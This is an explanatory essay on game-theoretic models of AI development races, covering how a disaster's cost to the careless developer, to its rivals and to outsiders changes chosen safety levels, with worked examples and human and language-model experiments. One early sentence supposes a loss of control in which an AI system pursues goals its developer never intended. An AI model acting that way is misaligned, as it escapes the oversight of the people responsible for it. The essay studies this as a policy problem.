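# Who bears the cost of an AI catastrophe in race models

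## What a race model assumes about who pays for a disaster

A race model is a mathematical game in which several developers, which may be companies, research teams or states, compete for a prize and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. Economists wrote early versions around 1980 about firms racing for patents. Researchers later applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where the prize might be the market for the first very capable system and haste might cause a disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a technological race as one in which the first company to develop the technology gets the largest reward. They warn that this is an assumption, because in some markets latecomers do better by free-riding on the leader's research. Race models deal with markets where being first is an advantage.

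*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the AI race model that later papers cite. Each team has some level of capability and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that takes more care is therefore less likely to win, but less likely to cause a disaster if it does. Safety effort is the general term for what a developer gives up, in speed or money, to make a disaster less likely.

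The disaster may be an accident, deliberate misuse of the system by other people, or a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer never intended. In every case the modeller has to specify how much each developer loses. This assumption often takes up one line or a footnote, but the model's conclusions about safety depend heavily on it.

### Three different losses

Suppose an AI system fails and shuts down the record systems of several hundred hospitals. Its developer pays settlements and loses customers, and a regulator may ban the developer from selling the product again. Together, these make up the developer's own loss, *a*.

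A disaster may also hurt developers whose systems did nothing wrong. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) mentions two ways this could happen. The disaster may set off a government backlash and an "AI winter", a long slump in the whole field, or it may be so large that it endangers the assets and staff of every company. The rival's loss, h, is the amount a developer loses when a competitor's system causes the disaster. It can be negative if frightened customers switch to that developer.

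Hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm. The total damage, M, is the loss to everyone inside and outside the race. Compensation moves some of this loss from the victims to the developer without adding to it, so M includes each harm only once, whoever ends up paying.

The total damage, the responsible company's loss and its competitors' losses can change independently. A company can pay out no more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds that amount, further damage doesn't increase its loss. In a note, Askell and colleagues say they expect companies to give too little weight to the very worst outcomes for this reason. A ban on a whole class of AI systems could cost a competitor as much as the developer responsible for an accident, even if the accident itself did little harm.

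Most published models make one of two assumptions. Under developer-only risk, h = 0 and a developer loses something only if its own system caused the disaster. For example, in *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2019), careless participants risk a "personal setback or disaster". Under shared risk, h = a and every developer loses the same amount whoever caused the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, so the disaster hits all firms equally, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also assume shared risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

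Neither assumption covers people outside the race. Economists call harm to them an externality because it falls on people other than those who made the decision. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm. Their example is a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a brake fault. The fault could have injured pedestrians and other drivers who had never bought a Volkswagen, and so could not have punished the company by switching to another brand.

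In a race, a careless developer also imposes an externality of size h on its competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the fact that a lab bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds. Gan acknowledges that the calculation covers only losses to the labs, so even the paper's "coordinated" pace is the pace that suits the labs.

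### What equilibrium means

The best speed for one developer depends on how fast the others go, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is symmetric if all the developers make the same choice. Developers can reach an equilibrium without agreeing to it, and it can be bad for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest how teams might arrive at one: each team cuts its safety a little because the others have cut theirs, then cuts a little more, until further cuts no longer benefit it.

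### A worked example

The following example is invented, including its numbers, but it borrows two assumptions from existing models. As in Armstrong and colleagues, whether there is a disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. As in Gan, the odds of winning depend on the difference between the competitors, so if both speed up equally, neither gets ahead.

Two developers each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, which the example calls s1 and s2. Developer 1 wins with probability

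P = 1/2 + k(s2 − s1),

except that P never goes below 0 or above 1. The number k measures how much carelessness helps. With k = 2, a developer whose safety level is 0.1 below its rival's wins 70 percent of the time, and one that is 0.25 below wins for certain. The winner's system then works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets the prize, B, and the other developer gets 0. If it causes a disaster, the winner loses a and the other developer loses h. Developer 1 can therefore expect

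P × [s1·B − (1 − s1)·a] − (1 − P) × (1 − s2)·h.

The first bracket is what winning is worth and the last term is what losing costs.

To find the equilibrium, let developer 1 cut its safety by a tiny amount d. Two things happen.

1. Its chance of winning rises by k·d. Each bit of probability that moves from losing to winning is worth the gap between the two outcomes. When both developers have the same safety level s, that gap is s(B + a) − a + (1 − s)h.
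2. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its system is now less likely to work, by d. Every success that turns into a disaster costs it B + a, since the prize disappears and the loss arrives. On average this costs (B + a)·d/2.

At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

k[s(B + a) − a + (1 − s)h] = (B + a)/2.

Solving for s gives

s = [(B + a)/(2k) + a − h] / (B + a − h).

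If the result is below 0, the developers choose 0, and if it is above 1, they choose 1. The formula holds as long as h is smaller than B + a. A developer's payoff is concave in its own safety level, so the balance point is its best choice.

The table uses k = 2 and B = 1, which means that it measures the losses in multiples of the prize.

| Who loses in a disaster | Own loss a | Rival's loss h | Safety level s | Chance of a disaster |
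|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Only the developer whose system caused it | 0.2 | 0 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Only the developer whose system caused it | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Only the developer whose system caused it | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Both developers equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Both developers equally | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both developers equally | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0% |
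| Only the rival | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 94% |

### Why the safety levels differ

In the first row, where a disaster costs nobody anything, the developers still take some care because a winner whose system fails does not get the prize. But they take far less than they would like. Suppose both start at complete safety, where each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one drops to 0.75, it wins for certain and expects 0.75. The other's best response is 0.5, and the best responses after that are 0.375, 0.31 and 0.28, continuing down until both are at 0.25. Each now expects 0.125, a quarter of what it had at the start. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because both developers would be better off if both took care, but each has a reason not to.

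When only the careless developer bears the loss from a disaster, the formula simplifies to s = 1/(2k) + a/(B + a), and safety rises with a. A larger loss makes precautions more valuable to the winner. It also makes winning less attractive, because the winner is the one who might bear the loss, so developers gain less by rushing. At a safety level of 0.25 and a loss of 0.2, the right to launch first is worth only 0.10 on average, compared with 0.25 when the winner loses nothing in a disaster.

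The developers themselves do better when a disaster would cause them a loss. Each expects 0.15 from the race with a = 0.2 and 0.25 with a = 1, compared with 0.125 when a disaster causes them no loss. The threat of a loss also restrains the other developer, and in this example each gains more from that restraint than it expects to lose from a disaster.

Shared risk raises safety less than developer-only risk does. A loss of 0.2 raises the safety level only to 0.30, and a loss as large as the prize raises it to 0.50, compared with 0.75 under developer-only risk. One of the two reasons for care remains, because the loss still makes a failure worse for the winner. The other disappears because, if both developers are equally careful, each faces the same chance of the same loss whether it wins or not, so the loss doesn't affect how winning compares with losing. The formula shortens to s = (B +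 a)/(2kB).

Published models of shared risk differ in how much of the loss cancels out, depending on how they set up the race. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the equations that determine when each player moves. In the example here, it cancels only from the comparison between winning and losing. Each developer can still make its own system safer, and avoiding the loss is still a reason to do so.

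When losses are three times the prize, both assumptions lead to complete safety. A developer deciding whether to move away from complete safety faces no risk from its rival's system, which never fails at that point, so h doesn't affect the decision. Complete safety only requires the developer's own loss to be large enough.

Shared risk can also leave both developers worse off than if there had been no race. When a and h both equal the prize, each developer expects −0.25. If one withdrew and the other kept its safety level at 0.50, the one that withdrew would expect −0.5, because it would still suffer half the time and could no longer win. This overstates the loss from withdrawing, since a lone remaining developer would have no reason to hurry and would raise its safety level. The incentive to keep racing is harder to escape when several competitors remain. In the model from *The AGI Race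 and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race for artificial general intelligence once there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

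### Why harm to the rival makes things worse

In the last row of the table, the developer responsible for a disaster loses only the prize, while its rival loses 0.2. Safety falls from 0.25 to 0.06, although one might expect the extra danger to make everyone a little more careful, or at worst to change nothing.

A developer cannot make its rival's system safer. It can protect itself from a disaster caused by its rival only by winning, and it wins more often by taking less care. At a safety level of 0.25, the prize makes winning worth 0.25 and the rival's possible disaster makes losing worth -0.15. The gap between winning and losing is therefore 0.40, when it would be 0.25 without the harm from the rival's disaster. If a developer now cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by two points, which is worth 0.008, while the expected value of its prize falls by 0.005.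 Both developers therefore cut their safety, which makes each more dangerous to the other and gives both more reason to fear losing. They stop at 0.06, where the winner's carelessness is so likely to destroy the prize that rushing for it has lost most of its appeal. If h, the harm a rival's disaster does to the loser, were 0.25, they would cut safety all the way to zero.

Askell and colleagues think the same thing could happen in a real race. A company could win with a system it wishes nobody had built, if it thought its competitor's system would leave it even worse off.

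Askell and colleagues also list a high shared loss from mutual carelessness among the things that help companies cooperate. This seems to point the other way, but the two points are compatible because a developer can bear the loss from a rival's disaster in two situations. When both developers are careless, the prospect of that loss gives them a common reason to want a safer race. When a careful developer loses to a careless one, it also bears the loss, which makes being careful riskier. Askell and colleagues call this second situation exposure and count it against cooperation. Exposure determines the outcome in the example because nobody can make a binding promise or punish a broken one. In a race that goes on for years, with chances to watch and respond, the common interest may matter more.

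A loss that falls on the rival alone is an artificial case, but the same effect operates under shared risk, where it accounts for the entire drop in the safety level from 0.42 under developer-only risk to 0.30. With a fixed at 0.2, every increase in h lowers the safety level. Conversely, if the rival gained 0.2 from the other developer's disaster, for example by taking over its customers, the formula would give a safety level of 0.50. This is higher than under developer-only risk because the loser of the race could then gain something.

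### Two ratios

The developers' payoffs don't include total damage, M, so the formula doesn't either. With developer-only risk, a = 1 and M = 10, the safety level is 0.75, the chance of a disaster is 25 percent, and the expected damage is 2.5 times the prize. If M rises to 1,000 while a and h stay the same, the safety level and the chance of a disaster don't change, but the expected damage rises to 250 times the prize.

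Much larger models give the same result. *Both eyes open* models private regulators who watch AI companies, and it tests the effect of adding a harm to society that the companies do not expect to bear, such as one worth 20 percent of what society gains from having new AI capabilities sooner. The added harm makes the case for regulation much stronger but does not change the regulators' effect on the companies' behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms in their model would find restraint easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account.

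However, that would change a, the developer's own loss, and not only M. A bigger disaster often raises a by bringing bigger lawsuits or harsher regulators. Conscience raises it too, because, as Askell and colleagues point out, companies consist of people who care what their products do to others. A loss that a developer minds for that reason counts toward a as much as a fine does. The claim about M is only that damage does not affect a developer's choices if it reaches the developer in none of these ways.

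The internalized share, a/M, is the fraction of the total damage that the developer responsible bears itself. It is also the fraction of the benefit from precautions that goes to the developer taking them. If a = 1 and M = 10, the share is 10 percent, and nine tenths of the benefit goes to other people. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that deploy AI and face security breaches, uses a closely related measure. In a breach, the firm loses L and outsiders lose e times L, so the total loss is (1 + e)L and the internalized share is 1/(1 + e). If outsiders lose four times as much as the firm, the share is one fifth.

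The loss-to-prize ratio, a/B, compares what a developer would lose with what it hopes to win, and it drives the developer's behaviour. If B, a and h all double, the safety level does not change, so the loss in dollars means little unless the prize is also known. Under developer-only risk, a company that would have to pay 10 billion dollars after a disaster chooses a safety level of 0.75 if the prize is 10 billion dollars. If the prize is a trillion dollars, it chooses 0.26, hardly more than if a disaster cost it nothing beyond the prize.

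Two developers can bear the same share of the damage and choose very different levels of safety. A developer with a = 0.2 and M = 2 bears 10 percent of the damage, as does one with a = 3 and M = 30, but under developer-only risk the first chooses a safety level of 0.42 and the second chooses complete safety. The internalized share measures how far a developer's interests are from everyone else's, but predicting what the developer will do also requires knowing the prize.

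Even an internalized share of 100 percent does not bring the race to a socially good pace. If a and M are both 0.2, the developer responsible pays for all the harm it does, yet the safety level is still only 0.42, though both developers would be better off at 1. The example favors caution because it assumes that slowing down together has no downside, when in reality people might wait longer for useful products. Since no damage goes unpaid, the gap between 0.42 and 1 comes from the contest for the prize, in which a developer can raise its chance of winning only by lowering the other's.

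Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, similarly find that competition can make firms deploy too early, even where firms that maximized their joint profit would want what society wants. Gan tries to quantify the two forces. In a scenario with three racing labs, the contest accounts for about 94 percent of the extra pressure to hurry, compared with labs that act together, and the hazard externality accounts for the rest. Gan warns that the figure depends largely on the racing speed the scenario assumes. It also leaves out everyone but the labs, so it does not measure how much less they would hurry if they had to pay for all the damage.

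## The view that the careless developer pays

When a new system goes wrong, the company that built it is often the first to suffer and sometimes the only one. It may find a flaw in testing and halt the project for six months. Or its customers may find the flaw and cancel their contracts, and competitors pick up some of the business. If it has to recall the product, its competitors usually don't have to recall theirs. Assuming developer-only risk means treating such cases as typical.

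*To regulate or not* briefly justifies the assumption by arguing that a disaster may harm other participants and society, but that the threat is greater for the system's creator. Customers, courts and regulators can also usually tell whose product failed, and therefore whom to punish. The assumption fits best when somebody stops the failure early, because a flaw that never leaves the laboratory harms only the laboratory.

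This view is also worth taking seriously before the alternatives because, in the invented two-developer race, a loss that fell only on the careless developer raised safety more than the same loss shared by both. If developers rush even when the careless one alone would bear the loss, they will probably also rush in a one-off race where everyone bears it.

### The rules of the race

*To regulate or not* models two developers racing to complete W steps. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1, so a developer that always works unsafely finishes in W/s rounds instead of W.

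The market pays a benefit b in every round, and the developers split it in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins the prize B, and developers who tie split it. The paper mostly uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers then earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. A developer therefore earns more in every round by working unsafely, whatever the other does.

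The risk of a disaster deters developers from being unsafe. A developer that is unsafe throughout the race faces a disaster with probability p_r, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that probability. A developer hit by a disaster loses everything it has gained in the race, both the prize and the income from earlier rounds. An unsafe developer may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

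Each developer follows one of three strategies. It can always be safe or always be unsafe, or it can start out safe and then copy whatever its rival did in the previous round.

### Two thresholds for a short race

A race is short when the prize is much larger than the income from the rounds. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a market benefit of 4, so b and c hardly matter.

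The model measures success as average earnings per round. Two safe developers split the prize after W rounds and so average B/(2W) each. Two unsafe developers split the same prize after only W/s rounds, which gives them sB/(2W) each, but each of them keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. Being safe together is better for the developers when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W),

which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.33. Below it, both do better by hurrying, because they collect the prize in two thirds of the time and lose it in less than a third of cases.

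The other threshold concerns which behaviour spreads. Suppose half of all developers are safe and half are unsafe, and each is as likely to meet one kind as the other. A safe developer averages B/(2W) against another safe one and almost nothing against an unsafe one, which beats it to the prize. An unsafe developer averages (1 − p_r) × sB/W against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one. Adding up the two cases for each, safe developers earn more when

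B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5 this is 0.78.

The table gives the average earnings per round for B = 10,000, W = 100 and s = 1.5, leaving out the small income from the rounds.

| Chance of disaster p_r | Both safe, each earns | Unsafe developer facing a safe one | Safe developer facing an unsafe one | Both unsafe, each earns | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
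| 0.2 | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 15 | Safe |

*To regulate or not* names the three ranges. Below p_r = 0.33 is the "innovation zone", where developers hurry and are better off for it. Above 0.78 is the "compliance zone", where the danger keeps them careful. In the "dilemma zone" between them, developers hurry although they would all earn more if nobody did. At p_r = 0.6, they earn 30 each instead of 50. According to the paper, a regulator should enforce safety only in this zone, because below it enforcement would lower the developers' earnings, and above it they are careful anyway.

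### Copying instead of calculating

The model has a population of 100 developers, who choose strategies by imitation rather than calculation. Now and then, one developer compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The switch is more likely when the gap in earnings is larger. Developers also sometimes make mistakes or try a strategy at random. The paper uses these rules to compute how much time the population spends in each state over the long run. The 0.78 threshold comes from comparing how likely a lone safe developer is to convert an unsafe population with how likely a lone unsafe developer is to convert a safe one.

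Developers who calculated their payoffs instead of copying others would sometimes act differently. At p_r = 0.7, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 45, while two safe ones earn 50 each. A developer that trusted its rival to be safe would therefore be safe too. This holds when p_r is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing, so if the two distrust each other, both choose to be unsafe, which is also an equilibrium. Copying leads to the unsafe outcome because, in an evenly mixed population, safe developers average 25 and unsafe ones about 34.

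This affects what a regulator would have to do in the dilemma zone. Between 0.67 and 0.78, an agreement to be careful would hold without penalties as long as each side expected the other to keep it. Between 0.33 and 0.67, each side would gain by breaking the agreement, so it would need enforcement.

Copying reasonably describes how habits spread among many firms that compete repeatedly. It suits a contest for a single large prize less well, since the race may be over before anyone can see whose strategy worked. The model also assumes that every developer is equally likely to copy any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed developers on networks where they competed with and copied only their neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed.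 On networks with a few highly connected hubs, unsafe development became much rarer under nearly every setting they tried, in both short and long races. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential developers.

### More teams and longer races

With N teams the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

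The risk of disaster above which teams are careful without regulation is 0.78 for two teams, as before. It is 0.94 for five teams and would be 0.98 for ten. The threshold rises because one hasty team is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger field is more likely to contain one. With five teams, regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.94.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the problem can become too much caution instead of too little. With b = 4, c = 1 and nobody checking for unsafe work, developers are better off all being safe only when p_r is above 0.5. But starting safe and then copying the rival beats always rushing from 0.25 upwards. Between those values, developers are more careful than their joint earnings justify, and *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging them to take risks.

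That recommendation depends on a questionable detail in the payoffs. A developer that copies a hasty rival is unsafe in every round but the first, yet it faces no chance of disaster in the model. If it faced the same chance as its rival, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the gap would close.

### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were the same: 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

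The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The expected payoff from choosing Unsafe depended heavily on the maximum. If both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 points at the 10 percent maximum, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Yet from the second round on, people chose Unsafe in 64.0, 55.8 and 56.4 percent of their decisions respectively.

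Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but it failed. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

The drop from 64 to about 56 percent is the only sign that a bigger threat made people more careful, and it is weak evidence. The experimenters added the 10 percent group after seeing how the others had played. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and that allow for partners influencing each other.

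The rival's previous choice mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The analysis was exploratory, and the experimenters warn against reading this result as cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

The finding in the paper's title, about falling behind, has weaker support. Players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this result is barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. In a simpler version that does not separate rounds by the players' previous choices, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

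The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 do not apply to this experiment. An unsafe player could win the race but couldn't make it end sooner, so the pair gained nothing from unsafe play except higher round payoffs. Two always-safe players therefore did better than two always-unsafe ones once the maximum risk exceeded 0.13. A player who rushed and lost also faced no risk, which favors the loser unrealistically, since a developer in second place can have an accident too.

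The stakes were small, and the players were individuals pretending to be companies. A board that could lose its whole business might consider the odds more carefully. Still, the experiment was a fair test of whether developer-only risk makes people careful. The players could see their own accumulated risk on screen in every round, and most of the time they took the risk anyway.

### Language models in the same race

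*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares the human players with seven large language models in the same two-player game, with each model playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

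For five of the models, they also published the rate at each level of maximum risk, based on ten races per level. The table rounds these rates to whole percentages, and its first row has the human rates from the experiment.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
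| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the threat to their own winnings grew, as developer-only risk would predict. Claude Opus 5 responded even more sharply, playing unsafe in essentially every decision at the low risk and in almost none at the high one. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. A version of the copying model, which Pham and colleagues reconstructed for this game, predicts 99 percent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent and 2 percent at 90 percent. Neither the people nor the five models in the table showed a drop nearly that steep.

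It is not clear how much of this is a response to the incentives. Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could follow the game using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. The larger models may do better, but the paper does not report the same test for them.

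Describing the executive a model played as a risk-taker in the prompt, instead of very cautious, also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-nano the rise was 98 points, while raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent changed unsafe play by one point.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. The theory predicts a steady rise as the number of players grows, which neither model showed. The comparison is a poor test of the theory, though, because the payoffs and the prompt changed along with the number of players.

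Han co-wrote all four works, the two models and the two experiments. No independent group has yet repeated the results of any of them.

### What the loss leaves out

In the base model, a disaster can take away only what the developer has gained from the race. In a short race, that is the prize and a little income, so the developer's loss beyond the missing prize, a, is close to zero. The model belongs under developer-only risk, but it is a mild version because the careless developer keeps what it had before the race.

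Suppose instead that a disaster also cost the developer a sum equal to the prize, in fines, damages or lost business elsewhere. With s = 1.5, adding that loss to the same two comparisons lowers the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.33 and the lower one from 0.33 to 0.11. Developers would then become careful on their own at levels of danger where they still rush in the original model. Whether real accidents cost developers anything like that much depends on courts, insurers and customers, and can't be determined from the model.

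The model also gives careful developers a lower payoff than the usual argument for developer-only risk implies. When an unsafe winner suffers a disaster, it loses the prize and its safe rival gets none of it. But if customers leave a developer after a failure, some of them should go to its competitor. If the safe developer collected the prize whenever its unsafe rival failed, the upper threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.54. *To regulate or not* includes a variant in which the disaster hurts the rival, but this changes neither threshold in a short race.

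The calculation leaves out everyone outside the race. The paper defines social welfare as the players' average payoff, so "better together" means better for the developers. This makes the innovation zone look safer than it is. At p_r = 0.2 and s = 1.5, two hasty developers are better off than two careful ones, and the paper recommends leaving them alone, although each has a one in five chance of causing a disaster.

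If each disaster did damage to outsiders worth ten times the prize, and the prize were the only benefit, careful development would be better for everyone taken together once p_r passed about 0.016. The threshold for the developers alone would be 0.33. The 0.016 threshold would be higher if users also benefited from getting a useful product sooner. In either case, developers would keep rushing until p_r reached 0.78, because the damage to outsiders would not reduce their earnings.

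## The view that a shared catastrophe does not slow the race

Several models of shared risk predict that developers would keep racing even if a disaster would hurt all of them, whoever caused it. The models disagree on how much the potential loss restrains developers. In the most pessimistic model, the size of the loss has no effect on when they launch.

### Enmity

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If the winner's AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e. The term e, which they call "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. They leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

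Enmity can express the size of the prize relative to the shared loss. If losing a race that ends safely counts as zero, the prize B is e, and a disaster leaves a team 1 − e worse off, so a and h are both 1 − e. Enmity is therefore B/(B + a). An enmity of 0.5 means that a team loses as much from a disaster as it gains from winning, and 0.1 means that it loses nine times as much. At an enmity of 1, a is zero, so a disaster leaves a team no worse off than losing a race that ends safely.

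### How careful the teams are

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so µ shows how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ = 1, the least capable team, taking no precautions, ties with the most capable team taking every precaution.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. The trade-off is the one in the invented two-developer race. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, which is worth d·s·e/µ because a working AI is worth e more to the team that owns it. The cut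 also costs the team d/n on average, because its AI fails more often in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. In terms of the prize and the loss, s = (µ/n)(1 + a/B). For two teams this is the shared-risk formula from the invented race, (B + a)/(2kB), with 1/µ in place of k.

A larger shared loss therefore does make these teams more careful, but the loss has to be larger when there are more teams. At µ = 1, two teams take complete care once each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. Five teams need a loss of four times the prize, and ten need nine times. A cut in safety adds the same d/µ to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, the team is less likely to be the winner whose AI fails, so its own carelessness is less likely to hurt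 it.

Armstrong and colleagues plot the chance of a disaster for two and five teams, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. The table gives the values their formulas produce at µ = 1 under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity e | Loss-to-prize ratio a/B | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
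| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take large risks and strong ones take small ones. Because the strongest team wins, a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. When capability matters a lot, adding teams can therefore make the race safer, since the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. At µ = 1, it raises the risk, as the table shows.

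### Why a trailing team gives up on safety

The effect of enmity is easiest to see when two teams know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and works at safety level s. The trailing team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with probability of about s − Δ, so that is what it can expect. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, or (1 − e)s on average. Overtaking pays when

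s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

that is, when s is above Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e without giving its rival a reason to overtake, and no safer.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader works at a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The safety level rises to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and to 0.8 at an enmity of 0.25. If enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader works at complete safety.

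Bova and colleagues write the loser's payoff as (1 − e) times the winner's safety level. When e is 1, the payoff is zero whatever the winner does. A trailing team that dreads losing as much as a disaster gains nothing from the leader's precautions, so it has no reason to leave a careful leader in front. It still wants its own AI to work if it wins, but it prefers any chance of that to the certainty that someone else's AI will work, so it will give up almost all its safety for a chance to win. The leader has to cut its own safety until the trailing team can't overtake it even by doing this.

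Bova and colleagues use the same payoffs to study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives away half the prize, and firms consider the donations half as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 effectively falls to 0.67. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then work at a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.2. If firms consider the donations as bad as a disaster, the clause changes nothing.

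It isn't obvious how high enmity would be in a real race. A company that comes second to market may lose a great deal of money, but a catastrophe that shuts down the industry or kills its staff would be much worse. An enmity near 1 therefore seems too high for companies, though it is less far-fetched for states at war. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad, and another asks whether that would still hold if Hitler had come first.

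Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that some of the people who built the atomic bomb feared a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity, which made his enmity practically zero. Later he was prepared to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls the precision of that figure a fantasy, since the real danger was that the physicists had picked the wrong model, and suggests that 1 percent might have been more realistic.

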